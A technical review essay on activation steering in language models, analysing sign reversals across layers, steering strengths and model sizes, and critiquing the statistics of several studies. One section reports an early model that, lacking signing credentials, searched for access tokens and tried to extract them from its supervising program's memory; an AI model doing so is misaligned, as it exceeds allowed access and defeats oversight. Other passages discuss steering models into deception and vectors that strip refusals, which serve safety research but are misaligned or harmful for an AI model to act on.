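Azizi and colleagues make the boldest claim about reversals between layers. They report that for three of four tasks, the CAA vector had the wrong sign at most of the layers they tested. They tested three layers for each task in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to steer the models toward positive sentiment, honest correction of misconceptions (sycophancy), respectful replies to provocation (toxicity) and refusal of harmful requests.

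Their explanation starts from a target token that would begin the desired answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. For a steering vector v, the loss L(v) is the average of −log p, where p is the steered model's probability of that token, so a lower loss means more of the behaviour. The steering Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope of L along entry i of v changes as entry j grows. The curvature of L along a unit vector e is e·He.

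Azizi and colleagues call the directions with the largest curvature sharp and those with the smallest curvature flat. They estimated the 15 sharpest and the 15 flattest for each model, task and layer, using 12 prompts. The largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. They argue that curvature mostly reflects how strongly the later layers turn a push into changes in the logits. A push along a sharp direction would then have large effects that vary from input to input, while a push along a flat one would barely affect the output.

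Sharp removal subtracts the part of the steering vector that lies along the 15 sharp directions. Suppose that an activation has two entries, with a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and that v = (0.2, 0.98), which has a length of about 1. Only 4% of its squared length is in the sharp direction, but its curvature is

0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 1 = 4.96,

and the sharp direction accounts for four fifths of that. Removing the first entry leaves (0, 0.98), with a curvature of 1 per unit of squared length. The cleaned vector still has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original. In the real vectors, the sharp part typically made up 1% to 5% of the squared length.

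Azizi and colleagues report inverted CAA vectors for sycophancy in all three models, for toxicity in Llama, and for refusal in Qwen and Llama. They scored each vector by the probability of the target token minus that of an opposing token, at the first word of the answer. They also scored the flat part of each vector, stretched to the original length:

| Model and layer | Task | CAA vector | Flat part |
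|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, layer 19 | Sycophancy | −0.028 | +0.317 |
| Llama, layer 20 | Toxicity | −0.010 | +0.390 |
| Qwen, layer 20 | Refusal | −0.006 | +0.013 |

They suggest that the sharp directions carry surface features such as wording and format. If those features happen to accompany the opposite behaviour, the CAA vector points the wrong way.

### A refusal vector that lowered refusal

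The effects on full answers were much larger. Azizi and colleagues generated answers to 50 harmful requests at a coefficient of 5 and counted refusals mainly by searching for stock phrases. Unsteered Qwen refused 78% of the requests. With a CAA vector meant to increase refusals, it refused 36% to 44%, depending on the layer. Llama's refusal rate fell from 62% to between 24% and 52%.

With the cleaned vectors, Qwen refused 88% to 98% of the requests and Llama 74% to 76%. Qwen's fall from 78% to 36% is about 4.7 standard errors, so chance can't explain it. Llama's rise from 62% to 76% is only about 1.5 standard errors.

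If the CAA vectors simply pointed the wrong way, negating them should have raised refusal above the unsteered level. Torop and colleagues improved steering by negating vectors for single attention heads, but negation didn't work here. At layer 10, Qwen refused 44% of the requests with the vector added and 68% with it subtracted, both below the unsteered 78%. At layer 14, Llama refused 24% and 38% respectively, against 62% unsteered. In all four refusal conditions that Azizi and colleagues call inverted, the cleaned vector outperformed the negated one by 23 to 38 percentage points.

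Curvature can explain why adding and subtracting a steering vector both lower a behaviour. The second-order term of the response, ½cα², is the same for α and −α, so if it lowers the behaviour in one case, it also does in the other. Because of this symmetry, curvature can't explain why a vector would steer in the intended direction at one layer and the opposite direction at another. For small pushes, the direction of the effect depends on the slope, which is a first derivative and not part of the Hessian.

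Other experiments by Azizi and colleagues suggest that Qwen's vector at layer 10 does have the intended sign at lower strengths:

| Test | Coefficient | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, by phrase search | 5 | 78% | 44% |
| Harmful requests refused, by phrase search | −5 | 78% | 68% |
| Harmful requests refused, by GPT-4o-mini | −3 | 94% | 24% |
| Harmless requests refused, by GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 4% | 16% |

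Subtracting the vector at a coefficient of 3 removed most refusals, and adding it made Qwen refuse more harmless requests, as expected of a refusal vector. At a coefficient of 2, Qwen fully refused 53% of the harmless requests. In a separate comparison with another refusal direction, the CAA vector at this layer gave a refusal rate of 92%. The fall to 44% is therefore more likely due to damage from very strong steering than to a sign reversal at layer 10.

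The phrase search may have exaggerated the fall. It classified 12% of Mistral's unsteered answers as refusals, while GPT-4o-mini classified 52% as refusals, and a manual check supported GPT-4o-mini's result. According to GPT-4o-mini's classifications, the ordinary CAA vector raised Mistral's refusal rate to 68%, and the cleaned one raised it to 88%.

Sharp removal may still be a useful repair. It beat ordinary CAA in all 25 comparisons of full answers, across sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. But a vector can beat a damaging one without improving on no steering. In one sycophancy test on Llama, the best cleaned vector only restored honesty to its unsteered level of about 0.765. In Llama, cleaning also cut the distance between the steered and unsteered predictions by a factor of three to four. An ordinary CAA vector with a smaller coefficient might do the same, so a fair test would compare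 the two at strengths that disturb the predictions equally.

### A score without a baseline

A more basic problem is that the first-word scores don't account for the unsteered model's probabilities. Azizi and colleagues define the score as the target token's probability minus the opposing token's in the steered model, and they count an input as anti-steered if the score is below zero. Suppose an unsteered model gives the target token a probability of 10% and the opposing token 30%. If steering changes these to 18% and 26%, the difference rises from −0.20 to −0.08. The input counts as anti-steered even though the vector worked as intended.

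In most conditions, the random vectors had anti-steering rates of 60% to 86% rather than the expected 50% or so, most likely because many inputs had negative scores before any steering. The sharp parts of the CAA vectors had rates of 53% to 100%. Azizi and colleagues interpret this as a reversal in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, but the lower rates are no higher than those of a random vector. The rates near 100%, such as those for refusal in Llama, are stronger evidence of a reversal.

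Without the unsteered scores, the direction of the small inversions is unclear. A score of −0.006 could be an improvement on −0.1 or a decline from +0.1. The flat parts' scores don't resolve this. If flat directions hardly affect the output, the unsteered score in Mistral should be close to the flat part's +0.317, and the CAA vector would have caused a real drop. But the random vectors suggest that the unsteered score was negative. In that case the flat part had a large effect, which contradicts that assumption.

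The refusal task has a further weakness, because its target token, "I", can begin either "I can't help with that" or "I'd be happy to help", which is how Mistral opened one of its harmful answers. A vector could raise the probability of "I" while lowering refusal, or the reverse. For sycophancy in Llama, Azizi and colleagues replaced the single token with six to eight tokens on each side and got a similar result, but they didn't repeat this check for refusal.

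### Twenty pairs

Each vector came from only 20 pairs of examples, and a sample that small can leave its direction uncertain. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) measured this uncertainty using pairs of stories written by a language model, such as one about honesty and one about deception. Vectors built from eight stories on each side separated new stories well, with a median AUC between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the model. But two vectors for the same concept, built from separate sets of eight, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the similarity was 0.91 to 0.93.

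A simple model fits these numbers. If each vector is a shared direction plus random noise, and the squared length of the noise falls in proportion to the number of examples N, the expected similarity is about

1/(1 + k/N)

where k measures how noisy the examples are. The values at N = 8 give a k between 9 and 12.5, which correctly predicts 0.91 to 0.93 at N = 128. For 20 examples, it predicts 0.62 to 0.69, or an angle of roughly 50 degrees between two vectors from the same recipe. Stories vary more than short paired answers do, so the vectors that Azizi and colleagues used may be steadier than this. Even so, an inversion at one layer may belong to the sample and not to the layer.

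### Larger samples and every layer

*How Far Can You Steer?* avoids several of these problems. It covers the same three models and Llama 2 7B Chat, with seven behaviours and 204 to 900 pairs per vector. It scanned every layer, measured each effect as a change from the unsteered model, and tested the chosen settings on new questions. Across 109 settings, steering changed the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). Random vectors of the same length changed it by about 0.001 on average.

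The search favoured layers where adding the vector raised the behaviour and subtracting it lowered it, so these results don't show how many other layers reverse the sign. The chosen layers, where steering works best, were 12–16 of 32 in Llama 3.1, 13–15 of 32 in Mistral and 17–19 of 28 in Qwen. Azizi and colleagues tested sycophancy in Mistral at layers 19, 20 and 21, well past that range, where an effect may be too weak for its measured sign to be reliable. Torop and colleagues also found few reversals when they steered whole layers of Gemma, and those were weak.

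Refusal was again less predictable in free text. A judge rated refusal in the four models' answers on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average without steering was 2.62. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 2.25, as intended, but adding the vector also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. With 24 prompts per model, a drop of 0.11 could easily be chance. But the vector did not increase refusal in full answers, even though it had passed a multiple-choice test at a carefully chosen layer.

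## Reversals as the steering strength grows

Even at a single layer, the sign of a vector's effect can change with its strength. In a dose reversal, the behaviour moves first one way and then the other as the coefficient grows. Suppose a vector raises the refusal rate from 40% to 70% at a coefficient of 1, but the rate falls to 55% at 2 and 25% at 3. The rate is already falling at 2, but the vector's effect there is still positive because 55% is above the unsteered 40%. At 3 the effect is negative. If these rates are averages over many inputs, the change in sign between 1 and 3 is a polarity flip.

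### When the text breaks down

Many curves turn back only because strong steering ruins the text. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), automated judges scored answers steered towards personas at coefficients from 1 to 20. The persona scores rose at first, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range, almost to zero, so the later decline in persona scores is weak evidence about the persona itself.

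Such breakdowns have a mathematical explanation. Each part of a layer rescales the activation to a standard length before using it. In the earlier toy example, a coefficient of 100 moves the activation (2, 2) to (302, 102). After rescaling, this is almost the same as the steering vector (3, 1) rescaled to that length, and the same is true of any other activation after such a large push. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the limit that a transformer's next-token probabilities approach as the coefficient grows. The limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so the model ends up writing much the same thing whatever the question.

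A breakdown can also produce a false shift in a fitted curve. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* compares steering in chat with steering in agents, which use tools over several steps. When OLMo-2-7B worked as an agent, its response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, but only 23% of the outputs were coherent at 30, and 1% at 43. The fitted curve implied that the model needed about 20 more units of strength as an agent than in chat to reach half of the full effect, whereas the measured responses crossed the halfway level at a strength about 4 units lower than in chat. The study excludes this case from its conclusions.

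Evidence for a dose reversal should therefore include coherence scores around the turn, as well as the usual random-vector control.

Some curves don't turn. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), refusals of harmful and of harmless requests both rose with the coefficient and then levelled off. Other curves are less regular. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for five traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, medium strengths worsened performance, while higher ones led to a stable new behaviour.

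The usual way of choosing a coefficient can miss a reversal. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, measured performance at regular steps between −2 and 2 and picked the largest coefficient in the range where performance was still rising. This is a sensible way to get a strong effect, but experiments at that coefficient can't show what happens at larger ones.

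### Features tied to forbidden actions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes reversals that begin well before the output degrades. The experiments used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers name each direction, called a feature, after the texts in which it is most active, and they can add it to the residual stream like any other steering vector.

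A user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied that it had signed before. The model then searched the file system for access tokens and tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

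Anthropic resampled the model's behaviour in this session while adding or subtracting the feature. With the feature subtracted, the model searched for credentials less often and pursued the task by ordinary means. With a moderate amount added, it also searched less often, but because it flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

Steering with either sign therefore reduced the bad action. But this was a single session, which Anthropic examined because the model had searched for credentials. If the unsteered model did so in most samples, the rate could not rise much, and almost any disturbance might have lowered it. Anthropic reports no random-vector control for this experiment, although it used one when steering against the model's awareness of being tested. The refusals are more convincing than the falling rate, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce explicit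 safety warnings.

In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of the feature made the misaligned action more common, while at higher strengths the model mostly refused. Because of this dose reversal, a developer who tested only at high strength could conclude that adding the feature makes the model safer, when a smaller amount makes it more dangerous. Anthropic doesn't show these curves, so we don't know how much more common the action became, or whether it later fell below its unsteered rate.

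### An idea and its bad connotation

Anthropic believes that these features carry both the idea of a forbidden action and the connotation that the action is bad. In its view, weak steering makes the idea more salient, so the model is more likely to act on it, while strong steering activates a guilt or refusal mechanism that overrides the action.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows that this could account for both patterns. Suppose the model takes the action only if the idea comes up and the model doesn't then refuse. The probability of the action is the product of the two probabilities:

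| Strength | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model goes ahead once the idea comes up | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Task A: idea comes up | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Task A: model takes the action | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Task B: idea comes up | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Task B: model takes the action | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

In task A, the action becomes more common and then rarer as the strength grows. In task B, the idea already comes up every time without steering, so adding the feature can only produce more refusals, and steering in either direction makes the action rarer. The credential search may have been like task B. If so, the feature worked the same way in all of Anthropic's settings, and only the starting points differed.

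Anthropic's evidence for the bad connotation is that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all stand for negative, agitated states. The closest were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13. That overlap is modest, since each of these vectors accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. Vectors for similar emotions also tend to resemble each other, so the ten matches are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be.

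The later layers alone could also produce the refusals. Safety training teaches a model to refuse when it detects something dangerous, so a feature that represented only "this code is dangerous", with no connotation of its own, might trigger a refusal once it was strong enough.

An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by removing the part of the feature that lies along the negative emotion vectors and steering with the rest. If the connotation causes the refusals, they should become rarer, and the bad action should keep becoming more common up to higher strengths. If the refusals continue unchanged, the later layers are probably reacting to the idea itself. The experimenter could also add the whole feature while blocking the refusal signal in later layers. Under either explanation, the bad action should then no longer become rarer at high strengths. If it still did, refusal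 would not be the cause.

### A deception vector that reversed

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) gives a full set of numbers for a dose reversal. In the experiments, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct received a fact and a reason to hide it. In one scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, and a failed guard on a press has injured a worker. Reporting the injury would bring heavy fines. A user then asks whether the failure caused an injury, and the prompt doesn't tell the model to lie.

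Luikham built a difference-of-means vector from the tokens of deceptive and honest answers to such prompts, and applied it at layers 19 to 32. GPT-4.1 Mini scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for fabrication, which means stating something false, and for coherence. Six random directions served as a control:

| Coefficient | Fabrication | Coherence | Fabrication with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
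| −1.5 | 35.8 | 80 | 3.1–11.8 |
| −1 | 20.4 | 99 | 4.1–10.5 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 4.5–7.0 |
| 0 | 6.2 | 100 | |
| 0.5 | 28.5 | 98 | 4.2–7.1 |
| 1 | 40.8 | 95 | 3.9–7.3 |
| 1.5 | 47.8 | 86 | 3.4–7.4 |

Subtracting a small amount of the vector reduced fabrication, as intended. Doubling that amount raised fabrication to more than three times its level in the unsteered model. The answers were still coherent at that strength, and the fabrication score was well above the range for random directions, so neither a breakdown in the model's output nor a general effect of disturbing the model explains the increase well.

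The result at −1.5 is less certain. Luikham rated 120 answers by hand to check the judge's ratings of deception. The two agreed in about 87% of cases at coefficient magnitudes up to 1, but only 73% at 1.5. The judge was also lenient about damaged text. Among the answers it scored below 90 for coherence, its average score was 50, while the human average was 24.

The reversal is less convincing for omission, or leaving out relevant facts. Subtracting the same vector lowered the omission score from 49.7 to 37.4 at a strength of 0.5, but the score was 55.2 at 1 and 75.4 at 1.5. The score at 1 is within the range for random directions. At 1.5, coherence had fallen to 56, and an incoherent answer leaves out facts whether or not the model is being deceptive.

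At a strength of 1, adding the vector raised fabrication by 34.6 points and subtracting it raised fabrication by 14.2. Half the sum of these changes, 24.4 points, is the part of the effect common to both signs, and half the difference, 10.2 points, is the part that reversed with the sign. Between strengths of 0.5 and 1.5, the common part grew from 9.2 to 35.6 points, while the part that reversed shrank from 13.1 to 6.0. Curvature would produce a growing common part, but the split is distorted at low strength because fabrication could not fall by more than 6.2 points from its starting level.

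Results from a second set of prompts may help explain the common part. When Luikham instructed the model to fabricate, its unsteered score was 91.0. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 81.8, 60.0 and 49.2 at the three strengths, with no reversal. Scores for the two sets of prompts were 85 points apart without steering, but only 13 points apart at −1.5. Strong steering seems to have made the answers depend less on the prompt, as the mathematical limit would suggest.

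If so, the model may have been losing track of the facts it was given and so making fluent false statements. The judge would score these as fabrication, though they would be closer to mistakes than lies. Subtracting the vector in scenarios where the model has no reason to lie would test this. If false answers became just as common there, subtracting the vector would be damaging the model's use of the prompt rather than making it more deceptive.

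Luikham also tried three other vectors, built from the last token of the prompt or from instructed deception. With all three, fabrication was lowest at a strength of 0.5 and then rose somewhat, but never above the range for random directions. The best of them kept fabrication between 1.0 and 3.7 at all three strengths. Detection accuracy again did not predict how well a vector worked for steering. The vector that reversed came from the answer tokens, where probes detected spontaneous deception with 93% accuracy, compared with 53% at the last prompt token.

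### The same coefficient is a different dose

The coefficient at which a curve turns has no fixed meaning across models, because vectors and activations differ in length. The relative dose takes account of both:

r = |α| × L / H

Here L is the length of the steering vector and H is the typical length of an activation at the steered layer. To give model B the same relative dose as model A, the experimenter solves for B's coefficient:

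α_B = α_A × (L_A / H_A) × (H_B / L_B)

Suppose model A has a steering vector of length 4 and activations of length 80, so each unit of the coefficient moves an activation by 5% of its length. Model B has a vector of length 6 and activations of length 40, so each unit moves an activation by 15%. Suppose also that, in both models, a push of p% of activation length changes the log-odds by 0.2p − 0.01p². The change peaks at a push of 10% and becomes negative above 20%.

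| Coefficient | Push in A | Effect in A | Push in B | Effect in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | +0.44 | 7.5% | +0.94 |
| 1 | 5% | +0.75 | 15% | +0.75 |
| 2 | 10% | +1.00 | 30% | −3.00 |

A researcher who tested both models only at a coefficient of 2 would report opposite signs. At a coefficient of 1, they would report identical effects, although A's effect is still rising with the coefficient and B's is already falling. By the formula, a coefficient of 2 in A matches 2 × 0.05 × 40/6, or 0.67, in B, where the effect is also +1.00.

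In practice, the same stated strength can move activations by different distances in different models. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, built refusal vectors from several data sets for Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two chat models trained from the same base model. They scaled every vector to a length of 1 and defined the strength scale at layer 13. They steered at layer 16, where activations are longer than at layer 13 by a factor of 1.36 in Tülu and 1.14 in Llama, and multiplied each strength by the model's factor. A strength of 5 therefore moves an activation by 6.8 in Tülu and 5.7 in Llama.

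In Tülu, the unscaled vectors ranged in length from 2.77 to 5.92, so moving an activation by 6.8 takes a coefficient of 1.15 with the longest and 2.46 with the shortest. In Llama, the lengths ranged from 2.37 to 5.42, and a move of 5.7 takes coefficients of 1.05 and 2.40. Even in one model, then, two vectors for the same behaviour can move an activation by very different amounts at the same coefficient. Bodin and colleagues point out that longer vectors would look more efficient for reasons unrelated to their direction.

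Labeling errors in the examples also change the effective steering strength. If a fraction f of the pairs has swapped labels, those pairs contribute −v on average, and the resulting vector is (1 − 2f)v. With 20% of the labels swapped, the vector keeps its direction but has only 60% of its length. Anderson and colleagues found in real models that wrong labels shortened the vectors considerably but barely changed their direction. Increasing the coefficient would compensate for most of this.

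Differences in vector length can also confound explanations of why the output collapses. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the autonomy vector still worked at a coefficient of 3, whereas the deference vector made the output collapse. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* takes this as evidence that the direction of the push matters as well as its size. But the autonomy vector had a length of 10.6 and the deference vector 28.5, so multiplying by the coefficient gives pushes of about 32 and 86. The difference in size alone might explain the collapse.

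Anthropic avoids part of this problem by stating strengths as fractions of the average activation length. In its test-awareness experiments, which subtracted vectors at every layer, about 0.1 was the highest strength that kept degenerate output negligible. That figure doesn't carry over directly to steering at a single layer, because changes at many layers can add up. The same is true of Luikham's coefficients, which are used at 14 layers.

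Measuring steering strength relative to the typical activation length removes much of the difference between models but not all of it. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, the strength needed for half of the full effect in chat ranged from 4.8 in Llama-3.1-8B to 2,320 in Gemma 3 12B, a factor of 479. Dividing by the typical activation length reduced the factor to 21.7. Without Gemma the factor was 2.7, so most of the remaining difference came from that one model.

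The steering strength needed also changes with the task and the prompt. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B needed a strength of 33 to reach half of the full effect in chat but only 21 when acting as an agent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in their simplified transformer, the strength at which a token's probability peaks varies with the context. A fixed strength may therefore be below the peak for one prompt and above it for another.

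## Whether the sign holds between model sizes

Developers often test a steering method on a small model, where experiments take less compute, before using it on a larger one. This only works if the effect has the same sign in both models. A fair test would compare models from one family, so that little besides size differs. The Pythia models are well suited to this because their developers trained every size on the same data in the same order. The experimenter would re-extract the vector at each size from the same examples, steer at the same relative depth (layer 13 of 32 corresponds to layer 32 or 33 of 80) and use the same relative dose. The test would give a signed effect with an error bar at each size.

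The experimenter also has to choose the layer in advance. Many studies try every layer and report the largest effect, which is almost bound to be positive. If a vector had no real effect at any layer and the measurement errors at different layers were independent, the largest of 32 measured effects would average about 2.1 standard errors above zero, and the largest of 80 about 2.4. Errors at neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which makes the bias smaller. Reporting only the largest effect could also hide a flip at most of the layers, as long as one layer worked in both models.

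### Refusal in three sizes of Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, came fairly close to this design. They built CAA vectors for refusal in the chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, steered one layer at a time through the whole model, and recorded the change in the probability of the refusing answer. The largest effect shrank as the models grew. They summarised it with the curve

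y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass through three points, so these values should be close to the measured peaks. For the same reason, the fit is no evidence that the decline is exponential or that it levels off at 0.081. Nearly all of the decline happens between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

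The peak effect had the intended sign at all three sizes. Subtracting the vector also worked at all three, and changed refusal more than adding it did. Panickssery and colleagues' figures for the 13-billion-parameter model show the same asymmetry, with a rise of 0.08 and a fall of 0.22. Ali and colleagues suggest that safety training has already pushed these models close to the maximum amount of refusal, which leaves more room to reduce it than to increase it. That could also explain some of the decline in the effect with size, if the larger models refuse more to begin with. Ali and colleagues prefer a different explanation for the decline, that the extra computation in a larger model outweighs the vector's influence. Measuring the effect in log-odds would help distinguish the two explanations.

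Ali and colleagues also mention an "inversion effect between layers", but they don't discuss it further and report no error bars. The peaks describe only the layers where steering worked best, at about 40% of the depth in every model. If the inverted layers lie at different relative depths in the three models, a vector applied at some other fixed depth could change sign with model size.

### Twenty-three concepts in Pythia

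*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) covers more model sizes and more concepts, though the concepts are simpler. Each concept has two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" for the continent of a place. The steering vector is the mean activation on prompts with the first answer minus the mean activation on prompts with the second. Billa added this vector to the model's activations on prompts whose correct answer was the second, and measured how much the probability of the first rose.

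| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts classed as steerable, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in the target's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The first row counts the concepts that Billa classes as steerable, meaning that the model's output weights, applied directly to the activations at some intermediate layer, pick the correct answer on more than 10% of prompts. This test, known as the logit lens, involves no steering. Its rank correlation with the strength of steering is 0.86 in the two largest Pythia models but only 0.42 in the smallest. The growth from five concepts to nine therefore means that more concepts could be decoded with the output weights. It doesn't show that steering failed or reversed on the other 18 concepts in the smallest model.

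The second row does measure steering. The average effect is positive at all five sizes, so it does not flip. The 3.4-fold increase with size that Billa describes depends entirely on the smallest model. The 410-million-parameter model responded about as strongly as one 17 times its size, and the effect fell by two fifths between 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Without error bars, we can't tell whether that drop is real.

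An average over 23 concepts could also hide reversals in individual concepts. Billa lists the concepts separately for another model, Gemma 2 2B, and none of the effects is negative. But each is the largest effect across the model's 26 layers, so it would be negative only if the effect were negative at every layer. When Billa used a different rule to choose the layer for arithmetic prompts, the effect was −2% of the best layer's effect.

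There is better evidence that the ranking of concepts by strength carries over between model sizes. The logit-lens score in Qwen2.5-1.5B had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the steering effect in Qwen2.5-7B. A developer could use a small model to find concepts that will respond strongly in a larger one. Those concepts are also the least likely to change sign by chance, though the correlation measures strength, not sign.

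### Other methods, and a vector that stops working

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It covers the widest range of models of any of these studies, but it didn't test CAA. One of its three methods, DoLa, compares the model's final predictions with those from an earlier layer and favours words whose probability rose in between, on the theory that factual knowledge enters in the later layers. DoLa doesn't add a vector.

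Accuracy on FACTOR, a test of factual text completion, shows how easily a table can suggest a flip:

| | Smaller model, without → with DoLa | Larger model, without → with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B, 70B) | 72% → 73% | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 76% → 76% | 85% → 86% |
| Qwen 2 (7B, 72B) | 69% → 68% | 82% → 82% |

In Llama 2, the sign changes from plus to minus as the model grows. But if DoLa changed the outcome on 5% of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, and rounding to whole points adds more uncertainty. The other two families don't repeat the pattern. On a second test, TruthfulQA, DoLa didn't change Llama 2 7B's accuracy, but it lowered Llama 2 70B's by 3 points and the two Qwen 2 models' by 2 and 5 points.

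The other two methods were function vectors, which Shih and colleagues also used, and task vectors, which replace an activation instead of adding to it. Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer and, for function vectors, strengths from 0.5 to 64. Many models still showed no improvement, and some got worse, though a drop in accuracy may only reflect damage to the output. Whatever caused the failures, these results are a good reason to distrust a method tested on only one or two models.

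*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post from 2026, reports a small experiment on the Gemma 3 models. The vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, which is a falcon. The experiment counted the answers containing the word "owl" when the models were asked what type of bird a caracara is, with the vector added at different strengths. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still solve simple coding problems, but the larger ones became incoherent first. The pattern was the same for two more questions, which were tested only on the three smaller models.

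This is weakening, but the experiment could hardly have detected a sign flip. If a model already never calls a caracara an owl, a vector with the wrong sign can't lower that rate, so it would look the same as a vector with no effect. The post's author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers, with more redundancy, and that a false fact is an especially hard target. In the comments, a reader who steers through the model's weights reported no clear limit between 270 million and 12 billion parameters. The weakening may therefore be specific to simple vectors or to this question.

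### Carrying a vector from one model to another

All of the steering vectors so far were re-extracted at each size. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tested transferred vectors instead. They fitted the map between two models, a matrix T, by least squares. A steering vector v from the first model becomes vT in the second. For example, with

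T = (1 0 1; 0 1 −1)

the vector (1, 2) in a model with two entries becomes (1, 2, −1) in a model with three.

They applied this to eleven concepts in Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 10 of the 108 results for transferred vectors, the model showed less of the intended behaviour than without steering. In all ten cases, the target model's own vector had also failed on the same measure, so the map never reversed a vector that otherwise worked. Two of the ten were for refusal in Qwen2's free-text answers, where the rating fell even though the probability of the refusing option had risen.

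The map was necessary even between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have the same width. Without it, the refusal vector from Llama 3.1 lowered Llama 2's refusal from 74% to 45%. Replacing the map with a random matrix gave results near 50% for most concepts, as expected from random choice. Such a result looks like successful steering if the unsteered probability was well below 50%, and like a reversal if it was well above.

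The main result may be closer to re-extracting the vector from the second model than to testing transfer, because Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same example pairs that define the concept. If there are fewer texts than entries in the first model's activations, the least-squares map can normally reproduce the second model's activations on those texts exactly. The transferred CAA vector would then be identical to the re-extracted one. The activations here have around 4,000 entries, while CAA data sets typically have hundreds of pairs. The results are consistent with this. For survival instinct in Llama 2, the model's own vector gave 60.00%, and the two transferred vectors gave 59.95% and 59.97%.

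Fitting the map on texts about a different concept avoids the problem. The vectors still worked in most cases, but 22 of the 108 results in the published table were worse than no steering. Most of these drops were small. The largest was in Llama 3.1, whose refusal score in free text fell from 4.92 to 2.82 out of 10 with a vector from Llama 2. With 50 questions scored out of 10, the standard error of that difference can't be much more than 1, so the drop is at least two standard errors. However, one or two drops of that size could occur by chance among 108 comparisons. The two models also belong to different generations of Llama.

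Only one of the experiments took a vector from a small model to a large one in the same family. A harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B raised the share of harmful answers in Qwen2 7B from 0% to 88%. In the small model, the same vector never raised the share above 54%. An effect this large leaves no doubt about the sign. But the map was again fitted on examples of the concept, so the large model's activations on those examples helped to shape the vector. To find out whether a small model's honesty vector would work in a large one without collecting examples for the large one, a developer would need a map fitted on unrelated text.

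### Behavioural directions in a shared space

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, ran 300 reference prompts, called anchors, through each model and described each direction by its cosine similarities to the 300 resulting activations. These descriptions have the same length whatever the model's width, so directions from different models can be compared without fitting a map between the models. They compared directions for ten contrasts, including harmful and harmless requests, sycophantic and non-sycophantic text, and positive and negative sentiment.

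In Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, directions for the same contrast had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise this agreement, so the figure is somewhat inflated. For Gemma 2 9B, the average similarity to the other four was only 0.19, and some of its directions pointed the opposite way.

What this would mean for steering follows from how Kim and Han carry a direction into a new model. They average the descriptions from the other models to get c, and compute Aᵀc, where each row of A is an anchor's activation in the new model, centred and scaled to length 1. If v is the new model's own direction, then

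(Aᵀc)·v = c·(Av)

and Av is the description of v in the shared space. So whenever Gemma's description points against the average, the transferred vector also points against Gemma's own vector. That would be a reversal caused by the transfer, and re-extraction would avoid it. It still wouldn't settle how Gemma behaves, because the effect depends on the readout as well. Detection was less bad than the cosines suggest. Classifiers trained on the other four families reached AUCs between 0.56 and 0.97 in Gemma, so none of the ten came out backwards.

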